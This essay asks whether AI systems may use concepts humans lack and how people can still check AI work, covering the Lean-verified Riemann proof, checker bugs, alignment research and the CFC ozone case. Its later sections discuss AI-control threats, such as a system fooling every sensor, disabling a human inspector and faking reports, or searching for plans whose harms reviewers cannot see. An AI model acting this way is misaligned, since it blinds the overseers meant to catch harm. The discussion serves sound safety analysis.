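Donald Davidson gave a different argument against the idea in his 1974 essay *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*. He asked what could persuade us that a creature had a language we couldn't translate at all. Before we could call its noises a language, we would have to work out what some of them meant, and that already requires translation. If we could translate most of what the creature said, we would agree with it on a great deal and could use that agreement to describe any remaining differences.

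The argument casts doubt on the idea of a mind whose concepts are entirely alien to ours. It is much weaker against the idea of a mind that shares most of our concepts and has a few that we lack, which is more likely to describe an AI system trained on human writing.

Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). Some people have a permanent mental age of nine and can never understand general relativity. Nagel asks us to imagine a species in which everyone is like that. Relativity would still be true in their world, and anyone who suspected that there were truths none of them could ever understand would be right. Nagel thinks we could be in the same position relative to some other kind of mind.

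Nagel's example seems to show that the idea of closure makes sense. But it gives no reason to think any particular truth is closed to us, and it works only if the reader already has the concept the imaginary species lacks.

### Representing without grasping

People on both sides often use "understand" to mean either forming an accurate representation of something, such as a theory that makes correct predictions, or grasping that representation intuitively. In *Psychological closure does not entail cognitive closure* (2017), Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn conflates these two abilities. He describes how baffled people feel when they think about the mind and the brain, then concludes that the correct theory is inaccessible. But people might find the correct theory and still be baffled by it.

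A tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, shows the difference between reasoning about an object and picturing it. A square has four corners and a cube has eight. Each new dimension doubles the number, so a tesseract has 16. This calculation is easy to follow, and mathematicians can work out far more about tesseracts, but probably none of them can picture one the way they picture a cube.

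Quantum mechanics is a more serious example. Physicists use it to make extremely accurate predictions, but many of them say that it makes no intuitive sense. According to Boudry and colleagues, beginners have to trust the mathematics and calculate even trivial results, while experts can often tell that a conclusion is wrong before finding the mistake, and have a rough idea of the answer before calculating it. So grasping seems to come in degrees, and people can get better at it with training.

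Chomsky gives a more pessimistic account of similar progress. Galileo and his successors thought they understood something only if they could explain it as a machine whose parts push on each other. Newton's gravity acts across empty space, which Newton considered absurd. Chomsky argues that physicists never came to understand how this could happen. He says they lowered their aim from making the world intelligible to having intelligible theories about it, and later generations forgot that anything had been lost. Boudry and colleagues would say that people got used to a strange idea, as they did to the moving Earth.

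It isn't obvious how to settle this disagreement, but an evaluator may not have to. Engineers can use Newton's theory to judge whether a bridge will stand, even if action at a distance makes no sense to them. Not understanding a concept does more harm when nobody has specified what to calculate, because a beginner who can only follow a procedure will struggle to notice that it is the wrong one. If people couldn't represent the relevant property at all, they would have no theory to calculate with.

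### Xeno-representations

Most of this literature discusses imaginary minds or other animals, but Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) propose in *Xeno-Interpretability* to look inside language models for concepts that humans lack. A "xeno-representation" is a distinction that a model represents and uses but for which people have no adequate concept. Formally, the xeno-representations are the set M \ H, where M is the set of distinctions the model uses and H is the subset that people can interpret.

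They support the idea with an argument about the sizes of infinite sets. Any description in words, mathematics or code is a finite string of symbols. Someone could list all such strings, starting with the shortest, so there are no more descriptions than whole numbers. Now suppose that a model's internal state can vary continuously, which gives it infinitely many possible states, and count every set of states as a property. Georg Cantor proved that any set has more subsets than members. If D is the set of properties that have a finite description, ℕ the whole numbers and 𝒫(Z) the set of all subsets of the states Z, then

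|D| ≤ |ℕ| < |𝒫(Z)|,

so some properties have no finite description.

Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have a finite number of states, N, and 2^N properties, one for each set of states. For example, ten units that can each be on or off have 1,024 states and 2^1,024 properties. Specifying a property by marking each state as in or out takes 1,024 bits. Hardly any properties have a much shorter description, because descriptions of up to 1,000 bits can cover fewer than one in eight million of them.

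The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't show which properties a trained model uses. There are also uncountably many sets of temperatures, and a thermostat set to 20 degrees responds to only one of them, the temperatures below 20. Any distinction that a trained network computes has a finite description, because the network's parameters and the procedure for reading off the result provide one. That description might run to billions of numbers and be useless to a person. Length is an obstacle, the same one ARC met with its small networks, but it doesn't require a concept that human minds can't form. Pierucci and colleagues agree that only experiments can show whether models use such distinctions.

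The examples offered so far of concepts beyond human minds are hypothetical. In one, the same feature inside a model responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes a program's result. "Violated expectation" roughly covers all four, but the feature might represent something more exact. One explanation for the lack of real examples is that researchers usually start from a human concept, such as refusal or deception, and search the model for it. This is a good reason not to treat the familiar-looking results as a fair sample, but it isn't evidence that unfamiliar concepts exist.

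Groups of AI systems trained to cooperate might be a likelier source of such concepts. Pierucci and colleagues review earlier experiments which found that these systems can develop efficient codes that people find hard to interpret, and that systems that start out using human language can drift away from it when only success at the task is rewarded. But a code that people can't read can still express ordinary distinctions that they understand, as an encrypted weather report does.

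### Locating a concept before naming it

The more useful part of the proposal is a way to study a representation without first working out what it means. Researchers would look for an internal pattern that recurs across many prompts, then change it and see whether the model behaves differently. If Z is the strength of the pattern and Y is something the model might do, they would test whether

P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z)),

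where "do" means that the researchers set the value themselves instead of waiting for it to occur.

For example, suppose a model searches the web in 40% of tasks, and strengthening the pattern raises this to 60%. If random changes of the same size leave the rate at 40%, the pattern probably has a specific effect on searching. Researchers would then repeat the test on new data, because testing many patterns can turn up an effect by chance. Monitors could watch for the pattern or suppress it before anyone had a name for it.

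A pattern becomes a candidate xeno-representation when it is stable and has reliable effects, but attempts to describe it keep failing or disagreeing. The last condition is the weak one, because networks can store several features in overlapping patterns. A pattern that responds to proofs, music and arguments between friends might be a mixture of familiar concepts that the researchers haven't separated. The researchers might also have stopped too early. And since the definition only requires that people have no adequate concept now, it covers concepts people could learn as well as any they never could. Pierucci and colleagues say they don't want to declare any representation permanently unknowable, and they hope some will eventually be translated.

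### Closure or a very long course

If one person learns a concept, it isn't beyond human minds. Failing to teach a concept, however many times, doesn't prove that it is beyond us, because the next lesson might work. But some failures would be much better evidence of this than others.

Suppose researchers teach people a machine concept and test them on new cases with two possible answers, so that guessing scores 50%. One group scores 52% after 100 hours of lessons, 60% after 1,000 and 68% after 10,000. The group is learning, and gains eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in time. If the trend continued, they would reach 90% after about 5.6 million hours, or 70 working lives of 80,000 hours each. This is the swamp, and no individual will have time to reach 90% unless better lessons or tools speed up learning. A group that stayed at 50% while improving normally at other difficult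 subjects would look more like a case of closure.

Bad teaching could produce the same flat scores. In the experiment with magic eggs, people did far worse when they saw the hard examples first. So researchers would have to vary the lessons and let people use notation and computers and help each other. They could also give the lessons to an AI system that lacked the concept. If it learned the concept and people didn't, the lessons must have contained the necessary information, though perhaps in a form only a machine could use, as with Gemma's "lack".

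An explanation of why people fail to learn a concept would be more convincing evidence of closure than the failure itself. Chomsky thinks that experiments could map the limits of human cognition, and a good theory of those limits should predict which concepts people will fail to learn. Suppose it predicted trouble with any concept that requires keeping track of a dozen interacting quantities at once. If people failed on all such concepts, whatever the subject, but succeeded when a diagram reduced the load, the problem would be memory, which the right tools can overcome. If they failed with every available aid, on exactly the concepts the theory predicted, that would be the best evidence for closure anyone could hope to get.

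McGinn's example can't be tested this way, because nobody has the theory of consciousness that teachers would need to teach. Machine concepts are easier to test, since the machine can supply examples and mark the answers. In the closest thing to such a test so far, the four chess grandmasters solved more of AlphaZero's puzzles after one short round of study, which is some evidence against closure in chess.

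## Accepting a result without understanding it

People who lack a concept, temporarily or permanently, can sometimes still judge work that depends on it. They need a criterion they understand and a way to check whether the work meets it. In November 2026, mathematicians accepted a proof of the most famous open problem in their field on this basis, before anyone could fully explain how it worked.

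The problem was the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Primes become rarer among larger numbers at a predictable average rate, and the hypothesis limits how far the actual count can stray from the prediction. Formally, it is a claim about the zeta function, which for s > 1 is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1/1^s + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to almost all complex numbers. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has real part ½.

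On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with the company's AI model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Torres (2026) writes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that there was no paper to read because, as Alpöge explained, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A person who read one line of the code every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need about 16 years to read it all. Alpöge himself had not yet mastered all the mathematics in it.

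### How a computer checks a proof

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People could in theory do this check by hand, but they use computers because it has so many steps.

Suppose a Lean library contains a proof that the square of any even number is even, and a proof that 6 is even. Someone can combine them to prove that 36 is even. The checker substitutes 6 into the general theorem, confirms that the second proof meets the theorem's condition that the number is even, and accepts the step. It would reject an attempt to prove in the same way that 49 is even, because the library has no proof that 7 is even.

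The same kind of comparison works for terms from advanced number theory, so checking them requires no understanding of what they mean. Each theorem rests on earlier ones, and the chain ends at a few axioms that Lean accepts without proof. Alpöge's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

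### What people still had to read

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) They used four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out a few days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), after OpenAI released its 722 AI-written manuscripts.

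| Buzzard's question | What could go wrong | Answer for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match what mathematicians mean? | A small slip produces a different theorem | Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib |
| Does the code compile? | Parts of the proof may be broken | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does the code prove that statement? | It may prove something weaker, or change a definition | Two independent tools found an exact match |
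| Does the proof exploit a bug in the checker? | The checker may accept a false proof | Several independent checkers accepted it |

Computers did most of this work, but a person has to answer the first question. Buzzard illustrates the danger with a short attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean: if a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3, then a^n + b^n never equals c^n. This statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement but never a proof of it. A mistake that made a statement trivially true would be worse, because a proof of it would pass every check.

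The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, two of the 175,187 files contain the whole claim. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had also described Mathlib's version of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof, so nobody had tailored it to fit Claude's argument.

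Other theorems have statements that take far more reading to check. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of definitions that aren't in Mathlib. The company Axiom Math has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, since most mistakes in them would presumably have made it false.

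Sometimes the Lean code doesn't match the paper. Buzzard estimates that for 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, found a subtler mismatch in OpenAI's work on the equations of fluid flow. The Lean proof didn't correspond to the written argument, so the successful Lean check was no evidence that the written argument worked. Alpöge's proof didn't have this problem because it had no written argument.

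### Fooling the checker

The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that Lean accepted. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the program that makes the final check on every proof. A week-old version of an independent checker, nanoda, also accepted it because of an unrelated bug.

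Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) compares running an independent checker to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either, and reports no known case where such a checker caught an error that the main one had missed. This is a fair criticism of the record, but nanoda's developers had fixed their bug before anyone reported Lean's, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the disproof.

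Lean's developers responded with a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker but not in the software that runs it. A second version, con-ron, reduces that risk because it is written in another programming language. The proof, which the official Lean kernel checked, also assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent.

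Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under close human supervision, but nanoda and the official kernel, which other people wrote, also accepted the Riemann proof. The result therefore doesn't depend solely on one AI model checking another's work. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, adds that he hasn't seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unprompted. A false proof would have to get past several programs with different authors and designs, which seems much less likely than an error in an ordinary long paper.

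### What people understand so far

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the code, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that turn it into the hypothesis. The estimate is an upper limit on certain weighted sums over the primes up to x. For every small ε, and over long ranges of x, the sums are at most

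x^(1/2 + 9ε).

A zero with real part 0.6 would make such a sum swing by about x^0.6. Suppose the estimate limits the sum to x^0.55. At x = 10^100, the swings would reach about 10^60, which is 100,000 times the limit of 10^55. A zero like that therefore can't exist, and a small enough ε rules out any other real part above ½ in the same way. The zeta function's symmetry then rules out real parts between 0 and ½, because a zero with real part 0.4, for example, would have a mirror image at 0.6.

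The hard part is proving the limit. Alpöge and Claude's method uses theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Number theorists already knew about theta lifts, but this proof chains together about √x of them, which is about a million when x is a trillion.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 22 November 2026) is a 265-page guide for human readers, written with the help of AI models. It derives the hypothesis from the limit, then reduces the limit to thirteen claims, none of which it proves outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2 December 2026) gives a short derivation that needs the sum only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. It doesn't derive the arithmetic bound either. Both explain why the limit implies the hypothesis and leave the hardest part of the proof to the Lean code.

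On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a much shorter proof of the same theorems, in about 76,000 lines of code. All six checkers in Rubinstein's test accepted it. At ten seconds a line, a person could read it in under four weeks. They also posted a "readable" edition of about 300,000 lines, so the shortest version evidently isn't the easiest to follow.

Four days later, Axiom Math's *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026) extended the method to a large family of number systems. That family includes the ordinary rational numbers, so the result covers the original hypothesis. The proof relies on three results from the literature without reproving them. The extension shows that the method applies to more than one problem, but a result published under an AI company's name is weak evidence that people understand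 it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres cites, expects distilling the ideas to take years.

### Time, concepts or both

The length of the original code was mostly a time-limited barrier, and Sernau's group removed much of it within five days. The mathematics is harder to classify, because the proof combines existing knowledge from many fields with some new ideas.

The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador used software to sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof was spread over 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields, both the highest figures among the five. These figures are rough because Zador isn't a mathematician and the software relied partly on file names.

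Breadth should be less of a problem for a group of mathematicians, because different members know different fields. But if nearly a third of the connections cross fields, it isn't enough to give each specialist a separate part. Someone has to understand both sides of each of these connections, and people who do may be scarce. Specialists could learn the other field, so for most of them this is a learnable concept gap.

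The Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to work that explains "the new ideas in this proof", and two number theorists discussed with Scientific American what those ideas could make possible. Zador reports that mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in the proof. These views are compatible because a chain of a million theta lifts is a new idea that mathematicians can define entirely in existing terms. AlphaZero's chess concepts similarly seem to combine familiar ones in unfamiliar ways.

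People probably lack the time to understand the result, along with several concepts they could learn. Nobody has identified a step that people seem unable to learn. However, this evidence is only two weeks old, and human-readable accounts leave out the part that contains the new ideas, so the result could still turn out to be harder to understand than it looks.

### A proof that nobody can survey

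In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem required changing what mathematicians meant by "proof". He said mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof, meaning that they could go through it and see for themselves that the conclusion followed. Nobody could do that with this proof, so he thought accepting the theorem meant relying on something like an experiment.

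De Toffoli and Duede make a similar complaint about Alpöge's result in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They write that mathematicians have historically been able to understand and share proofs. A proof gives a reader reasons to believe a theorem that don't depend on anyone's word, because the reader can in principle check it alone. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman says he believes results checked in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority".

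They have a point, but mathematicians rely on authority even when proofs are readable, since few of them check every theorem they use. A readable proof can also be wrong. On the day Alpöge released the Lean proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on the draft. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil wrote that readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

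The four-colour theorem now has a formal proof as well, so people can trust a general checker that has passed many other tests instead of a program written for that one problem. This makes a mistake less likely, though the proof is no easier to survey. Mathematicians seem increasingly willing to accept proofs checked this way, even when they can't survey them. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that an AI result about the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere now seems to be generally accepted because Claude translated the entire proof into Lean.

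Much of the dispute is about what the reader wants from a proof. Someone who only needs to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true can rely on the checkers, but someone who wants to know why it is true, or to use the same idea elsewhere, still has to understand the argument.

### Judging by results

Most AI work doesn't come as a formal proof, but people can often test something without knowing how it works. The 10th-century reader who couldn't understand the air conditioner's blueprint could have someone build the machine and switch it on. A controlled trial can show whether a drug helps patients recover even if no doctor knows its mechanism.

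When nobody can test a piece of work, people may still be able to judge it by its source's track record. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. A reader who can't follow a string theory textbook can still ask who wrote it and how reliable they have been. Carlsmith expects people to rely more on this kind of evidence as AI systems produce work that is harder to judge directly.

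Track records are much better at revealing common failures than rare ones. Suppose an AI system has designed 300 air conditioners and all of them worked. If 1% of its designs were faulty, the chance of a perfect run would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so a fault rate that high looks unlikely. For equally strong evidence against a fault rate of 1 in 10,000, about 30,000 designs would all have to work. The calculation also assumes that the next design resembles the earlier ones, which is least likely to be true when the system has come up with a new idea.

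### Research without a test

Carlsmith applies these ideas to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, and asks how people could judge such research if AI systems did it. Some of this research can be judged by a simple number, such as how often a model cheats on a set of tasks. Much of the rest resembles ordinary science, where researchers can test claims with experiments and check reasoning with formal methods such as mathematical proof.

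Carlsmith uses "conceptual research" to mean work that neither experiments nor formal methods can check. Examples include philosophy, predictions about the distant future, some political debates and overall strategies for building AI safely. People can evaluate such work only by thinking and arguing about it, and the long disagreements in these fields suggest that this doesn't work very well. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because experiments could test its predictions.

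Wentworth objects that ordinary science also depends on judgements that experiments don't supply. While looking up how quickly nerve cells reabsorb some chemical messengers, Wentworth found estimates of about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would only have confirmed both numbers, so someone had to think of an explanation for the difference before anyone could test it. Wentworth thinks the shorter estimate measured how long the chemical took to drift out of the gap between cells, and that the researchers mistook this for reabsorption.

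Carlsmith can answer that the example is still ordinary science, because once an AI system suggests the explanation, people can design an experiment to check it. Wentworth replies that this works only when the system finds a problem. If the system reports that a paper is missing nothing important, no experiment can confirm that.

Wentworth's reply identifies a weakness of judging work by tests. A proof checker would reject a formal proof that left out a necessary step, but a scientific paper or safety plan can pass every test people thought of and still omit the most important consideration. A critic could look for omissions, but then people would have to judge whether the critic had missed anything.

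Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that experiments can help a lot. If AI systems could do experimental alignment research as well as the best human experts, they could run many studies of debate, interpretability and other aids to human judgement, and people could then use the best of these aids on conceptual work. That order seems sensible, but the studies would need questions with known answers, which are scarcest in philosophy and long-term strategy. People would therefore have to hope that a method that works on science also works in those fields.

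### What a usable criterion requires

Mathematicians could check the Riemann proof because they had stated the hypothesis in their own terms. If an AI system proved a theorem about an object of its own invention, checkers could confirm the proof was valid, but people might still not understand what the theorem was about. They could read the definitions, but these might be as hard to understand as the proof.

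Bastounis and colleagues prove that translating mathematical text into formal language without changing its meaning is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, because ordinary mathematical writing is ambiguous. This worst-case result is not a serious obstacle when experts can examine a short statement together. It is more worrying for goals such as "a city people would want to live in", which nobody knows how to state formally.

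A precise criterion can also leave out part of what people want. "Prove the Riemann hypothesis" was a clear goal, and the Lean code fully achieves it. But many mathematicians hoped to learn something about the primes from a proof, and Zador notes that many have called proofs like this one sterile. The omission did little harm because everyone noticed it and people immediately started working on explanations. In other cases, the missing part could be less obvious. For example, cold air shows that an air conditioner cools the room, but not that its refrigerant is safe to breathe.

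Finally, someone has to be able to run the test safely. This was an issue even for proofs, since compiling an AI system's Lean code means running a program it wrote. When Buzzard tested Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he isolated it from the rest of his computer in case it deleted his files. For the Riemann proof, the final checks ran on an exported copy that couldn't execute any commands.

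Physical tests can be harder to isolate. Engineers can try a new air conditioner in an empty room, and doctors can give a new drug to a few volunteers before offering it to everyone, although some harms appear only after the trial ends. A small trial may be impossible for a gene that spreads through a wild population, because releasing it in one place could spread it everywhere.

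## Whether a missing concept can hide a bad outcome

Tests usually reveal only the harms that people think to look for. An AI system's plan could pass every test and still do harm through something that no one has a concept for. Even the most careful reviewers might then have no way to discover the harm.

### The argument for undetectability

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The plan works through concepts that people don't have.
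2. People need those concepts to judge whether the plan's consequences are good or bad.
3. Therefore, no review by people can reveal that the consequences are bad.

Yudkowsky argues for something close to this in points 29 and 30 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. Point 29 is that the outputs of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) affect the world through events that people only partly understand, so people "cannot inspect an AGI's output to determine whether the consequences will be good". Point 30 is about "pivotal" acts, which are powerful enough to stop anyone else from building an AI system that destroys the world. Yudkowsky argues that if people can't already carry out such an act, an AGI's plan for one must use something they don't know. He concludes that no pivotal output of an AGI is both "humanly checkable" and safe to use once checked.

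These points don't quite establish the first premise. People could be missing a fact instead of a concept. Yudkowsky's minimal example is the fact that a certain series of actions leads to the result people want. A chain of consequences can also be too long to follow even if every link is familiar. Both points could therefore describe a time-limited barrier.

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that any of this is impossible in principle. He expects that people with 100 years and unlimited attempts would find out which ideas work. He thinks the danger comes from having to succeed on the first attempt with a dangerous system, because a failure would leave nobody to try again.

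*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* collects reactions from eight members of Google DeepMind's alignment team. The two who commented on point 29 mostly or fully agreed with it, although one suggested that people might be able to judge a plan by evaluating the system's reasoning. Point 30 was among the most disputed on the list. One member rejected it on the grounds that checking work is easier than producing it, and another because they disagreed with the idea of a pivotal act.

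Point 30 also seems to require too much of reviewers. Yudkowsky supports it by arguing that if people can fully understand all the effects of a system's plans in advance, the system must be weaker than people in that domain. That may be right, but reviewers only need to know whether any of the effects is unacceptable. Mathematicians accepted the Riemann proof without following it because they understood the claim it had to prove. Reviewers of a plan could do something similar if they could say which harms they wanted to rule out.

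### Mechanism and harm

The truth of the second premise therefore depends on whether people understand how the plan would cause harm and whether they can describe the harm using concepts they already have.

| | People can state the harm | People can't state the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **People understand the mechanism** | A machine floods a workplace while filling a cauldron | A professor makes unwanted advances to an employee before anyone has a name for what is wrong |
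| **People don't understand the mechanism** | A refrigerant destroys ozone through chemistry that nobody knows | A plan destroys something of great moral importance that people have no concept for |

The second premise is plausible only in the right-hand column. If people can state a harm, they can look for it without knowing what would cause it.

### The refrigerant that passed its tests

Early refrigerators used poisonous gases, such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, that sometimes leaked. The engineer Thomas Midgley promoted a replacement called dichlorodifluoromethane, one of the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). At a chemistry meeting in 1930, he inhaled some of the gas and exhaled it to put out a candle, to show that it was safe to breathe and didn't burn.

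Reviewers studied the gas more carefully. Sayers, Yant and colleagues (1930) reported on it for the US Bureau of Mines in *Toxicity of Dichloro-Difluoro Methane*. *Fluorocarbon Toxicity* describes tests of refrigerants at Underwriters' Laboratories, a product safety organisation, in which groups of 12 guinea pigs breathed different concentrations of a gas. Experimenters removed three animals at a time from each group, after five minutes, 30 minutes, one hour and two hours. They chose short exposures to high concentrations because householders, repairmen or firefighters might face them.

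These were sensible tests for poison, but they couldn't show what the gas would do to the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet radiation. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they survive long enough to drift up into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light breaks them apart there and releases chlorine atoms (Cl). A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), then gives it up to a free oxygen atom:

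Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the reaction unchanged and can repeat it. According to the United Nations Environment Programme, each CFC molecule destroys thousands of ozone molecules this way.

The reviewers of 1930 had no account of this process, but they could have understood the question "Will this gas thin the ozone layer?", and scientists could have measured the harm. The World Meteorological Organization's *Milestones in the History of Ozone* dates the proof that most ozone is in the stratosphere to 1913. In 1926, scientists distributed six instruments around the world to measure ozone regularly.

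Measurements wouldn't have helped at first, because there was almost no damage to find. NOAA's *Defining the Threat to the Ozone Layer* reports that releases of the two most common CFCs were insignificant in the 1950s but exceeded 700,000 tonnes a year by the early 1970s. Even in 1973, the scientist James Lovelock wrote in *Nature* that the compounds' presence "constitutes no conceivable hazard", a statement that Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved* calls completely wrong.

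A year later, Molina and Rowland proposed in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes* that CFCs destroy ozone. According to UNEP, they calculated an effect so large that they didn't believe it at first. The chronology in the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's* shows that the United States banned CFCs in aerosol sprays in 1978, seven years before Joe Farman and colleagues reported the loss of ozone over Antarctica. People therefore discovered the mechanism 44 years after the 1930 reviews and saw the Antarctic damage 11 years later.

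The delay mattered because nobody could remove the CFCs already in the air. Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs might last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere. If these are average lifetimes and a constant fraction of the gas disappears each year, between 29% (e^(−50/40)) and 72% (e^(−50/150)) of a release would remain after 50 years. In *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, Farman wrote that the world seemed to have found a way out "by good fortune rather than good judgement".

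### Warning signs without a mechanism

Reviewers might have become suspicious of CFCs earlier, even without knowing the chemistry. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* distinguishes uncertainty, where people know what harm might occur but not how likely it is, from ignorance, where they don't know what the harm would be. It classifies CFCs before 1974 as a case of ignorance. It suggests that even in such cases, people can use simple properties as warning signs, such as persistence, which is how long a chemical stays in the environment without breaking down.

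According to UNEP, Molina and Rowland realised that all the long-lived CFCs ever released were still in the atmosphere, and decided to find out what happened to them. A reviewer in 1930 could have asked in ordinary words what would happen to CFCs after their release. But persistence is only a weak sign of harm, since argon also lasts indefinitely and doesn't harm the ozone layer. The persistence of CFCs would have been a reason to keep investigating them, but not to ban them.

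CFCs barely react with anything, which helped them pass the tests for fire and poison but also let them reach the stratosphere. Choosing a gas by its test results therefore favored the property that led to the harm, though nobody intended to hide anything. An AI system that searched thousands of plans for the one reviewers would like best could produce the same effect much more strongly, because harms the reviewers couldn't see wouldn't lower a plan's score.

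### Why ask only narrow questions

Christiano and colleagues try to get around missing mechanisms by asking an AI system only "narrow" questions, such as whether the diamond is still in the SmartVault. A question is narrow if the person asking already understands it and its answer would be clear to anyone who knew what was happening, so the system doesn't have to explain new concepts.

For example, a system might model a room as constantly changing fields and have no concept of a chair. Suppose someone secretly replaces a chair with an identical one, using a method no person understands. If the owner asks whether it is the chair they sat on a minute ago, "yes" would clearly be a false answer. The owner can learn that something is wrong without knowing how the swap happened.

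Christiano and colleagues mainly want to know why things look normal. If a camera shows happy people, the usual explanation is that the people are happy and the camera works. But the camera could also be showing actors, robots built to look human, or people whose neurons are controlled by tiny computers. The system could answer that "something beyond your ken happened", which would be enough for the person to reject the plan. This is a good reply to the second premise whenever people can state the harm.

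They think narrow questions may also be enough for safety. If AI systems keep people safe and give them time to become wiser, their future selves can answer the harder questions about what they want. Good outcomes also shouldn't involve borderline cases of being alive or healthy. If it has become unclear whether someone is alive, something has probably gone wrong already, so people can reject the plan without settling what "alive" means.

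Critics doubt that a system could tell when a familiar word no longer applies unless it knew a lot about human values. In one example, a robot surgeon turns a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. All the organs work, and an owner who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would call the dog healthy. But it can't digest any food on Earth, so it starves. A mirror-image diamond would be just as good as the original, so whether the change matters depends on what people want from the thing.

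In this example, the owner could ask "Will the dog be alive in three months?" without knowing any chemistry, and the answer would expose the problem, whereas "Is the dog healthy?" could get a misleading answer. Broad questions about results seem the best protection against mechanisms that nobody has thought of. However, the three-month question would still miss a harm that appeared later, or one that left the dog alive but miserable.

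### Tampered sensors and irreversible harm

Narrow questions help only if the system answers them honestly, and nobody has a training method that guarantees that it will. Without honest answers, people have to examine the results directly. This worked for CFCs partly because nobody interfered with the instruments that measured ozone.

A system that chooses plans by what the sensors will show may find a single plan that fools all of them, so the chance that they all miss a theft can't be calculated as if they fail independently. For five sensors that each have a 10% chance of missing a theft, that calculation would give 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. People could also send someone to look, but in the worst case that Christiano and colleagues consider, the system incapacitates the visitor and writes the report itself.

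Results are also useless as a warning if they come too late to act on. The outcome Yudkowsky fears most is that everyone dies, perhaps within the same second. Nobody needs a new concept to see that this would be bad, but reviewers would find it hard to predict, and nobody would survive to observe it. The worst outcomes in this debate are mostly easy to state, so they belong in the left-hand column of the table.

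### Harm that looks like chance

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a system answering narrow questions may attribute an event to chance if people would do so. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number from 1 to 10, and he says 7 because tiny machines in his brain influenced a neuron. Alice never expected a better explanation than randomness, so "randomness" is an acceptable explanation for his choice. But if the machines had supplied his answer to "What is the capital of France?", it would be wrong to tell Alice that he had learned it at school.

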